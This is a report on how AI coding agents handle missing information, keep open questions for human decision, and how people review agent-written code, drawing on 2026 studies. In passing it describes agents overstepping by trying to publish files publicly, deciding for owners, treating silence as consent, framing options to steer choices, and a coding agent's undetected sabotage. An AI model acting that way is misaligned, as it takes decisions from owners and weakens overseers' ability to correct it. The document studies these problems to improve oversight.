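Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested how the number and quality of questions affect software repairs. They removed information from reports of real software faults and let one model ask a single round of questions before another model started on the repair. GPT-5 answered as the simulated user, using the full report. This is how the repairing model did on 250 reports:

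| Source of the questions | Average number of questions | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three repairs, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. In a separate analysis, repairs leveled off as the number of questions grew, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think the extra questions fill the repairing model's input with irrelevant text.

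A user can usually supply the error message but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. To train CLARITI, the researchers rewarded questions that the user could answer, that the report hadn't already answered, that fitted the fault and that sought the most useful kinds of information. Error messages were especially useful, and they were the subject of 26.4% of CLARITI's questions but only 10.2% of GPT-5's. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than when no questions were asked.

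Even CLARITI's questions were answerable only 37% of the time, judged by whether the full report contained the answer. The share that people could answer may be higher or lower. Someone who reports a fault can run the program again to find an answer, but they may also have forgotten or never understood a detail that a colleague added to the report.

### Training assistants to ask

CLARITI learned from rewards for good questions, but a model can also be rewarded when its questions improve the result. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model this way to help people describe pictures for an image generator. They took very detailed descriptions, hid between 1 and 15 details from each and let the model question a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description. Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the model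 could ask one question per hidden detail. With no questions allowed, the trained model did no better than the original, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guessing.

The model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it tended to ask too few and recovered fewer details. The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users who might end the conversation at any time. They expected this version to ask the most valuable questions first, but it had no clear advantage, even with other impatient users.

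They then tested the model trained with patient users on 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 for the original model, and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. Their final images were also closer to the target, as measured by image-comparison software. But the trained model's questions were longer, and participants exchanged more words with it in total, so counting questions alone would exaggerate how much effort they saved.

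The CLEAT method directly estimates whether asking a question is better than carrying on. The researchers run the agent several times from the same point in a task, both with a particular question and without it. The question's value is how much better the results are, on average, when the agent asks it. A separate small model, the controller, learns to predict these values. Once the controller is trained, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, and otherwise carries on. This is close to the ask-or-proceed rule if the measure of success includes a penalty for taking up the user's time.

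Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared CLEAT with 13 other methods in ten test settings, using a small open model. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten, scoring 63.7% on travel planning against 50.5% for the next best method. In some settings the lead was under one point, which could be due to chance. When the researchers favored questions that revealed the most about the user over those that most improved the result, performance dropped in all six settings they compared.

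The value of a question also changes as the agent improves, because a more capable agent may use the answer better or may no longer need it. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the controller while the agent continued to learn, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. A developer who trains an agent to ask well may therefore have to repeat some of that training for each new version.

### What simulated users leave out

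Most of these experiments depend on a simulated user who has the complete instructions, which real supervisors often lack. The developer in the billing case doesn't know how long the refund period should be, and even the product's owner may not have thought about it. To answer a question, a real supervisor may have to make a decision, consult a colleague or look at a first draft.

Simulated users also reply at once, don't tire and have no other work, so an extra question carries no penalty unless the researchers add one. Pu and colleagues measured the improvement per question but left measuring the supervisor's time to future research. Real people may give a hasty or mistaken answer, or change their minds after seeing the result.

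The experiment with 76 people is evidence that skills an assistant learns from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But participants stopped sooner with the better assistant, which the simulation hadn't predicted. The impatient simulated users stopped at random, while Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The participants also had the target picture in front of them throughout, whereas someone who asks for a briefing or a new feature rarely has anything so definite to consult.

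### When Claude Code stops

In real use, Claude Code stopped most often to offer users a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The company takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, and says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

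That may be right, but the figures don't show that Claude stops at the right moments. A complex task contains more choices. If it has ten times as many open choices as a simple one but Claude asks only twice as many questions, Claude is settling a larger share of the choices by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as the mode in which Claude first proposes a plan, may affect how often it asks. Claude also did the classifying, and the data come from before the default became auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working.

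The data also omit the questions Claude should have asked but didn't. To count those, researchers would have to examine the turns in which Claude guessed and find out whether the user agreed with the guess. The nearest evidence is from Tang and colleagues, who found pushback against agents that had misread the developer's intent. A question might have prevented some of that pushback.

### Asking at the start, as questions arise, or in a batch

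An agent that asks at the start reaches the supervisor while she still has the task in mind and before any work depends on her answers. Planning seems to prompt such questions. In one test by Pu and colleagues, agents required to write an explicit plan asked more often than agents given other kinds of instructions. They were also among the best on tasks that were impossible without the missing detail, although simpler instructions worked better overall.

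But some questions only come up after the work has started. The agent in the billing case learns that old invoices are a problem only after it has read the invoice code. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend asking about a specific gap before the first action that depends on it. The agent can therefore build the support staff's search page first, but it should ask about credit notes before it writes the code that corrects an invoice.

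Asking each question as it arises keeps the agent from building on a guess, but it interrupts the supervisor every time. Suppose a developer supervising an agent needs two minutes to answer each of three questions, plus three minutes to recall the task each time she is interrupted. Answering the questions separately takes her 15 minutes. Answering them in one batch takes 9, because she has to recall the task only once.

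Batching also makes smaller questions worth asking. If the agent has a 0.95 probability of guessing right about credit notes, guessing loses 3 minutes on average, too little to justify a separate five-minute interruption. But if the agent is already interrupting her, the extra question takes only 2 minutes, so the agent should include it. It should still list the questions separately so that she doesn't overlook one.

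Waiting to collect a batch of questions can take more of the developer's time than it saves. Suppose the agent builds on its guess for an hour while it collects other questions, and undoing that work would take her 30 minutes. If the guess has a 0.7 probability of being right, waiting adds 9 minutes of work for her on average and saves her only 3. Batching works best when the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answers.

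None of these experiments compared the three approaches directly, so the best mix for real supervisors is uncertain. The calculations suggest that an agent should ask at the start about whatever it can already see is missing, then collect later questions until one of them blocks the next step. LookOut gave users time to read a message before it offered help, and waited longer when the message was long. A coding agent could similarly hold a question until the supervisor finishes reviewing another task. If the supervisor is away when the agent can't continue without an answer, the agent needs to record the question instead of settling it without telling her.

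## Keeping unresolved questions open until the human decides

In the billing case, only the product's owner can decide how long customers have to claim a refund and whether the system may change old invoices. An agent that reaches such a question can usually keep working without an answer, even though much of its later work will depend on one. By the time the owner reviews the finished work, there may be little left to decide.

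### How a question closes without a decision

Once the agent has written 30 days into the refund function and its tests, other work starts to depend on the number. If the agent then builds the screen for support staff and the email to customers, both will contain the words "within 30 days." Each step follows sensibly from the one before, and the agent's final message may mention only "a refund window" or leave the window out.

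Suppose the owner would rather offer 60 days than 30 and considers the difference worth about four hours of a developer's time. On the first morning, the change takes five minutes, so the owner would choose 60. A week later, 30 appears in the code, the tests, the screen, the email and a translated help page. Changing it now takes ten hours, so the owner would reasonably keep it. The owner can therefore answer differently depending on when the question is asked, even after thinking carefully both times. After release, the change takes still more work because customers have read the promise.

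*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts their responses to missing information into five kinds. An agent can ask and wait, ask while continuing work that depends on the answer, go ahead without asking and flag its assumption, go ahead and treat the assumption as fact, or leave out the dependent part without explanation. If an agent asks but keeps working, the human may have to discard more work the longer they take to answer, even though this looks like the most considerate of the four ways of not waiting. Flagging an assumption protects the supervisor only if they read the flag.

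Agents don't always act on an ambiguity they can recognize. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites research in which models often identified an ambiguity when asked about it, yet answered the same kind of request directly. Automated checks catch some bad defaults, mainly dangerous ones. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

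Supervisors can also lose the chance to decide by not replying. An agent writes "I'll use 30 days unless you object," hears nothing, and the next morning treats the limit as approved. Developers who run several agents told Long and colleagues that they often miss agents' questions, so silence may mean only that nobody read the message. Going ahead without a reply is reasonable for small choices that are easy to reverse, as long as the agent records "no reply" rather than "approved."

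Sometimes another agent supplies the answer. Suppose the coding agent asks a reviewing agent about the refund period, and the reviewer replies that 30 days is standard. The coding agent writes "30 days, confirmed" in a project file, and the next agent to open the file finds what looks like a company decision. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* also cites evidence that agents act on claims in files or logs without checking them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, describes how the company's models should behave. It gives messages from assistants and tools no authority by default, so the reviewer's reply would count only as information. Agents could still look for a decision the owner had already made, such as a refund clause in a contract.

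A supervisor who reads only the summary may never learn that there was a choice. "Added refunds with a claim window; all tests pass" is accurate, but the owner can't tell from it that the agent chose the length of the window. Asking for confirmation afterwards doesn't help much. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint placed after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late."

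An agent can ask the owner and still determine the answer. Suppose it offers three refund periods: 30 days, "built and tested"; 60 days, "which would delay the release"; and no limit, "which would invite fraud." The owner picks 30, and the log shows a human decision. But the agent left out 14 days, didn't mention that the delay is five minutes, and gave no evidence of when customers usually ask for refunds. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), which presents a method for showing the choices an agent made, notes that users often have to notice that something is wrong and recognize the alternatives themselves. A fair list gives the same kind of information about every option and leaves room for an answer that isn't on it.

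### A procedure and a record

The following procedure is a synthesis of practices and proposals from several sources. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Detect the question. Before making a choice, the agent checks whether the instructions, the project's documents or the existing code already settle it.
2. Decide who may settle it. The agent can look up a fact, the developer can choose a code library, and the product's owner sets the refund period.
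3. Stop, or make a provisional choice that is easy to reverse. The agent should stop if work based on the choice would reach customers, overwrite data or take long to redo.
4. Record the question and everything that depends on it.
5. Get an answer from the person named in the record. The question stays open until that person replies.
6. Update whatever depended on the provisional choice, and note who decided, when and why.

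With some invented details about the company, the record for the billing case might look like this:

| | Refund period | Old invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How long after paying can a customer claim a refund? | Can the system change an old invoice, or must it issue a credit note? |
| Options | 14, 30 or 60 days, no limit, or another rule; each takes about five minutes to set now | Change the invoice, issue a credit note, or another method |
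| Evidence | The terms of service don't mention refunds. Of last year's 120 manual refunds, customers claimed 81 within 30 days and 112 within 60. | The code already issues credit notes for billing errors. The agent found no written accounting policy. |
| Provisional choice | 30 days, stored in one setting, with refunds switched off for customers | None; the agent works on other parts |
| What depends on it | The refund function, two tests, and the proposed support screen and customer email | The code that corrects invoices, and the revenue report |
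| Who decides | The product's owner | The product's owner, after asking the accountant |
| By when | Thursday noon, a day before the release | Tuesday, when the agent runs out of other work |
| If no answer comes | The release goes ahead without refunds | The agent stops |

The agent makes a provisional choice about the refund period because it can keep the number in one place and change it in minutes. It makes no provisional choice about the invoices because the two methods need different code, and overwriting an invoice may destroy the original. In both cases, a missed deadline leaves the company without a feature for a while. If the provisional 30 days took effect at the deadline instead, the agent would again be treating silence as consent.

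Suppose the owner replies on Wednesday that monthly subscribers get 60 days and annual subscribers get 14. That answer was not among the options, so the agent replaces the single setting with two, rewrites the tests, and corrects the proposals for the screen and the email. Without the list of dependent work, it might update the function and later send customers an email that still promises 30 days.

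Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. Detection seems to be the weakest step, since the agents in AM-BENCH rarely asked about a missing constraint. The experiments with simulated users show that answers can improve the work, at least when the agent asks someone who knows them. Evidence about recording decisions comes from small trials of new tools. No published study seems to have tested whether agents can name the right decision-maker, or what happens to the supervisor's total workload.

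### Tools that expose assumptions and decisions

Developers say they want something like this record. For *What Should I Do?* (2026), a set of guidelines on AI in software engineering, 816 participants described what they would need from AI in their development work. They wanted it to state its scope, assumptions and confidence, and one asked that it "flag uncertainty instead of sounding confident when it's guessing." Participants also wanted to trace design decisions to their source.

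*AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that examines code a model has already written and lists the design choices that the prompt never specified. The developer can then inspect, confirm or change each one. The main advantage over clarifying questions is that nobody has to know in advance what to ask. The tool's six categories of assumption are input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance and security. A refund period is a business rule and doesn't fit neatly into any of them, though the tool might catch it under input validation, because the code rejects late claims. The developer would also need to run the tool before other work builds on the code.

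Aporia, the tool in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), puts questions to the programmer during the design instead. It keeps the answers in an editable "Decision Bank" and turns each decision into a set of tests for the agent's code. In the billing case, the agent's original tests checked the code against the agent's own guess. With Aporia, the 30-day refund period should appear in the Decision Bank, where someone could challenge it, and changing it to 60 days should produce tests that the old code fails. In a study of 14 programmers, organizing the work around decisions kept programmer and agent in sync. A study this small can show how people use the tool, but not how many unwanted defaults it prevents. And because the questions go to the programmer, the programmer would still have to ask the owner about the refund period.

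*Agentic Path Maps* draws on multiverse analysis, in which statisticians repeat an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices to see whether the conclusion changes. An assistant could do the same to decide which questions to record. In the briefing case, it could draft the recommendation once from costs alone and once with employment law and the staff's wishes included. If the recommendation changes, the manager needs to choose the scope. If both drafts recommend against the office, a sentence stating the assumption may be enough. This works only for choices the assistant has noticed, and it would take a lot of work for a large software project.

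### Follow-up tasks as proposals

A similar rule can apply to follow-up tasks, such as the customer email, the support screen and the corrected revenue report in the billing case. The agent may describe a task but may not start it until a person with the authority to accept it has done so. Another agent's acceptance doesn't count. Each proposal should give the reason for the task, the supervision time it will probably take and any open question it depends on. The email, for example, depends on the refund period, so if it were accepted before the owner had decided, the agent would have to guess the period.

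An unanswered proposal for an extra task can safely count as rejected after a fixed time, because a company can usually do without the task, whereas a question stays open because the work needs an answer. Suppose a supervisor starts 10 tasks a day, each task returns three proposals, and each proposal lasts 10 working days. If she ignores the list, it grows to 300 proposals. If each task instead returns one proposal that lasts five working days, the list never exceeds 50. At 30 seconds per proposal, reading the new ones takes 5 minutes a day instead of 15.

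Applying these limits to every proposal would do harm. Once refunds go live, the revenue report will be wrong until someone corrects it, even if the proposal to correct it expires after five days. The correction should be part of the refund task and a condition for switching refunds on. The company can launch without the other two tasks. An agent limited to one proposal might also pack three tasks into it, or propose only the easiest task. Limits on the number and lifetime of proposals are untested. The closest tested measure is the explicit statement of scope that stopped coding agents from making changes outside their task.

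### Plans, specifications, trackers and drafts

Many teams already have tools that can hold a question open, although they built most of them for human colleagues.

| Practice | How it can keep a question open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | The agent proposes a plan and waits for approval before it edits anything | The plan contains a default that nobody has marked as a choice |
| Written specification | A section lists what is still undecided | The agent fills a gap the author didn't notice |
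| Issue tracker | Each question has an owner, a due date and links to the work it blocks | Someone closes old questions to tidy the list |
| Draft pull request | Colleagues can read the change, but nobody can merge it yet | Someone marks it ready while questions remain |
| Comments and tracked changes | A comment marks the doubtful sentence, and the writer accepts or rejects each edit | The writer clicks "accept all" |

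In the briefing case, the assistant could leave a comment beside the title asking whether to include the staff's wishes. The manager would see the question where it applies, but the board might receive the document with the comment still open. Software teams also risk leaving questions unresolved when agents work overnight. Anthropic describes research agents at Nuro that run through the night and return finished pull requests by morning. Any question that comes up during the night has to stay open until someone arrives, and that person will find it easier to approve a finished pull request than to reopen it.

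Plan approval is the only one of these practices with a usage figure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. Rejecting a plan usually means explaining what is wrong and waiting for a new one, which suggests that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them.

It is harder to tell whether they disagree about the right things. A developer could reject the refund plan twice over the choice of code library and then approve a version that still contains the 30-day limit. Anthropic's 39% figure is also per plan, and one task can produce several plans. If each plan has a 39% chance of rejection and users keep rejecting plans until they like one, they reject on average 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64, plans for every one they accept. They may reject some of those only to add a detail they had forgotten. The rate also depends on how good the plans are and on who sees them,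 since someone who asks for a plan presumably intends to read it.

Researchers could measure judgment by planting a wrong assumption in some plans, much as Anthropic's vendor planted a dangerous command among approval prompts. The participants would have to work on projects they know well, because recognizing 30 days as a mistake requires knowing what the company wants, whereas even a stranger can recognize a command that deletes a database. Even a well-judged approval covers only the agent's plan, so the supervisor still has to check what the agent did.

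### What developers tell their models about scope

Companies that train models also write rules about staying within a task. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI required the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which subgoals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. The assistant may ask for a wider scope but may not exceed the agreed one, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Any agents it delegates to must keep to the same scope. Every scope also has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

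OpenAI recommended storing the scope as a record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first lists its understanding in six points, including a $4,000 budget and nonstop flights, neither of which the user had mentioned. The list lets the user see these defaults, but the assistant asks for one reply to all six points, so a hurried user could approve the budget without noticing it.

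On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced that text with a version organized around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models whose actions have larger consequences need sound judgment for cases their instructions don't cover, but must still follow what people intend and accept human oversight. The new version includes guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Using this context could spare users some questions, but an agent may also mistake an old preference for a current decision.

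In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, although individual rules on scope may have changed. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the model, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. While fixing one bug, Claude should point out others it notices but need not fix them. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but avoid needless questions on simple tasks. Ideally, it should raise concerns before starting, as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that strict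 rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, while judgment adapts better to unforeseen situations.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which it intends to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*) and requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). For unresolved questions, the ban on hidden reasoning may be the most useful part, since a supervisor who can read the reasoning has some chance of noticing where the model guessed.

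Under both OpenAI's 2025 rules and Anthropic's constitution, the agent working on the revenue report should mention the problem and leave the correction until someone approves it. Neither clearly prevents the agent from setting the 30-day limit, because the refund function and the number inside it are both within scope. The 2025 Model Spec told the assistant to avoid trivial questions and assume that users have preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, who might well choose 30 days. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also calls for agents to fill in missing details autonomously while controlling real-world side effects, and the limit has no such effects until the code goes live.

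All these documents describe how the models are meant to behave. OpenAI said in the 2025 text that its models did not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude. A supervisor who cares about a particular decision is safer naming it in the task, for example by telling the agent not to choose a refund period itself.

### The objection that nobody will read the records

A supervisor who already skims approval prompts may ignore question records too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, only 41 of 203 respondents said they log or audit what their agents do, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Warnings don't guarantee attention either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious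 code even when a monitor showed them warnings. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight and sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

The objection is strong against records that only accumulate. But 63% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* require approval or warnings before risky actions, about three times the share who keep or audit logs. People seem more willing to use controls that stop an action than ones that only record it. A question record should therefore block a step the supervisor cares about, such as a merge, a release or an email. For example, if the owner ignores the refund question, refunds stay off, and a colleague will probably ask why.

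Blocking only works if there are few records. Ten tasks a day with two questions each would produce 20 records, which would take 40 minutes at two minutes each, plus the time to recall each task. An owner with that many would probably start accepting every provisional choice, and the queue would become another series of approval prompts. The agent should list minor assumptions briefly at the top of its report and reserve records for choices that would change the result and that only a particular person may make.

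A team can also check whether its records are worth the time by counting how often the decision-maker changes the agent's provisional choice. If the decision-maker changes 30 out of 100, the records are clearly affecting decisions. If the decision-maker changes only one, either the agent guesses well or the decision-maker has stopped thinking about the questions. To tell which, the agent could leave its provisional choice out of every tenth record. If the decision-maker's answers to those often differ from the agent's, they probably approved the others out of habit.

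## Reviewing finished work

The agent can write faulty code even after the product's owner has settled every open question. If the owner gives monthly subscribers 60 days to claim a refund, someone still has to check that the program allows them 60 days. This check is hard when the code looks finished and passes its tests, and harder when the reviewer has twice as many pull requests to read as a year ago.

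### What one reviewer catches

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review code written by an AI agent. Each of 36 participants, most with intermediate Python skills, used a coding agent for six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. To finish a task, participants had to get the code to pass a set of automatic checks, but the code with silent defects passed from the start. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

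The reviewers fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the misses, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it, so a team learns little by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Asking a reviewer how thoroughly she checked may be more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably check more than others.

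Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time may not explain why they found the defect, since correcting it and testing the correction also take time. Skill seems to matter too. The six beginners fixed about 17% of their silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. All these figures are rough because there were only 36 participants, with two silent defects each.

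### Why more tests may not help

One of the tasks was a billing function that works out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. With invented amounts, three possible tests give these results:

| Test | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge | $40 | $40 |
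| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Only the refund test is diagnostic, meaning that correct and faulty code give different results on it. A reviewer could run a hundred tests like the other two and learn nothing about how the code handles refunds. To write the diagnostic test, she has to think of refunds as a possible source of error and know that a full refund should bring the total to zero.

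Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in all 71 silent-defect tasks. The 43 misses break down like this:

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
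| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In the second round, participants added their own checks in 91% of tasks, about as often as in the first. But they recognized the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, apparently because they chose better tests and read the results more carefully. Between rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions did, and one participant then suspected "a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work rarely get such quick feedback on what they missed.

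People also seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from six people, so this is only weak evidence.

The billing defect was the easiest of the six, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. People responsible for a real product may also check more carefully than people doing short exercises, which one participant said felt low-stakes.

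Now that the owner has given monthly subscribers 60 days to claim a refund and annual subscribers 14, a reviewer can write two diagnostic tests for the refund feature in a minute. On day 45, the program should accept a monthly subscriber's claim and reject an annual subscriber's.

### Why an agent's code is harder to review

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other form of oversight. People usually know why each part of their own code is there, but with an agent's code they have to work it out by reading. One developer said their understanding stayed "very surface level", and another compared it to reading "somebody else's handwriting". One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size.

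How closely the developers read the agent's code depended on the job. One read and approved every line because the code belonged to a larger system and colleagues made decisions based on how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Each correction calls for another review, since an agent that fixes one thing may change others. Suppose a pull request has 400 lines, a developer reads 10 lines a minute, and the agent needs three rounds of correction. If she rereads everything each time, review takes 4 × 40, or 160 minutes. If each correction changes 40 lines and her review tool shows her which ones, she can read only those, and review takes 40 + 3 × 4, or 52 minutes. But she may not notice when a changed line breaks code she didn't reread.

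The developers used four shortcuts to get through the work, which Dhanorkar and colleagues regard as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Many of them reviewed the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. A plan is short and shows the general approach, so reviewing it is a good way to catch a wrong approach. But it can miss errors in the code, since the plan for the faulty billing function could have included the words "subtract refunds."

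They also assumed that passing tests guaranteed correct code. One argued that a team with complete tests would never need to read the code. That would work if someone had checked that the tests cover everything the product should do, but that person would have to review the tests as carefully as they would have reviewed the code.

Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes, and looked closer only if something seemed odd. Skimming can reveal a function that nobody needs, but it is much less likely to reveal a missing subtraction, because nothing on the page looks out of place.

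Developers also trusted the agent where they knew least. One released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers were similar. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but two models that learned from similar data, or received the same incomplete instructions, can easily make the same mistake.

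Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks. The interviews explain why people take these shortcuts, but they can't show how common each one is.

### A company that set out to double its output

A careful reviewer can avoid the shortcuts if she has time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where that time became scarce. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The study analyzes 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

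Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month between early 2025 and April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while these colleagues go from 20 to 22, the developer's output has grown by a factor of 1.3 and the colleagues' by 1.1. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.3/1.1, an increase of about 18%. Because developers started using AI at different times, the method can separate its effect from that of the announcement, which reached everyone on the same day.

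By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level. The calculation assumes that without AI these developers would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. But the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive people may use more AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

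The company ended up with 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews that included a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough picture in absolute numbers:

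| For every 100 pull requests before the mandate | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. That alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, since good code may need no comment. But the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled, as would happen if reviewers had no extra time to give.

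Open-source projects have also moved away from human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. This may partly depend on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, the rate of human review was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably caused it. The rate of human review was below 30% for accounts that submit pull requests in bulk with automated tools.

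Counts of human review also need care because the only person in a discussion may be the author. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) therefore separates these cases from reviews by someone else.

### What low revert rates don't show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change that caused trouble, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, pull request authors opened bug fixes no more often than new features.

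However, the share of pull requests that are reverts can fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. If 2 in every 100 pull requests used to be reverts, there would now be 2.8 in every 180. The rate would have fallen from 2% to about 1.6%, although the team would have 40% more failed changes to undo.

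Revert counts also include only the mistakes that someone notices, traces to a particular change and decides to undo. Nobody would revert the agent's 30-day refund limit, for example. If customers complained, a developer would change the number in a new pull request, which would look like ordinary progress. Repairing a faulty change is often easier than removing it when later work depends on it. People who read less of the code will probably also notice fewer of its mistakes. The same doubts apply to the finding that Anthropic's engineers deleted or reverted AI-written code no more often than human-written code.

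Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* gives much worse figures, citing data from the company Faros in which incidents per pull request rose by 243% and merges without any review rose by 31%. Osmani also warns that Faros sells products in this market, so it has an interest in alarming numbers. Incidents are still a better measure of harm than reverts, because a change can cause harm without anyone undoing it. He et al. had no data on incidents, so they can't rule out a similar increase at the company they studied.

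### From written code to released software

More merged code doesn't necessarily give users more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what each produced afterward.

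Developers who used autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone made 180% more commits, but they worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases to stages that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps.

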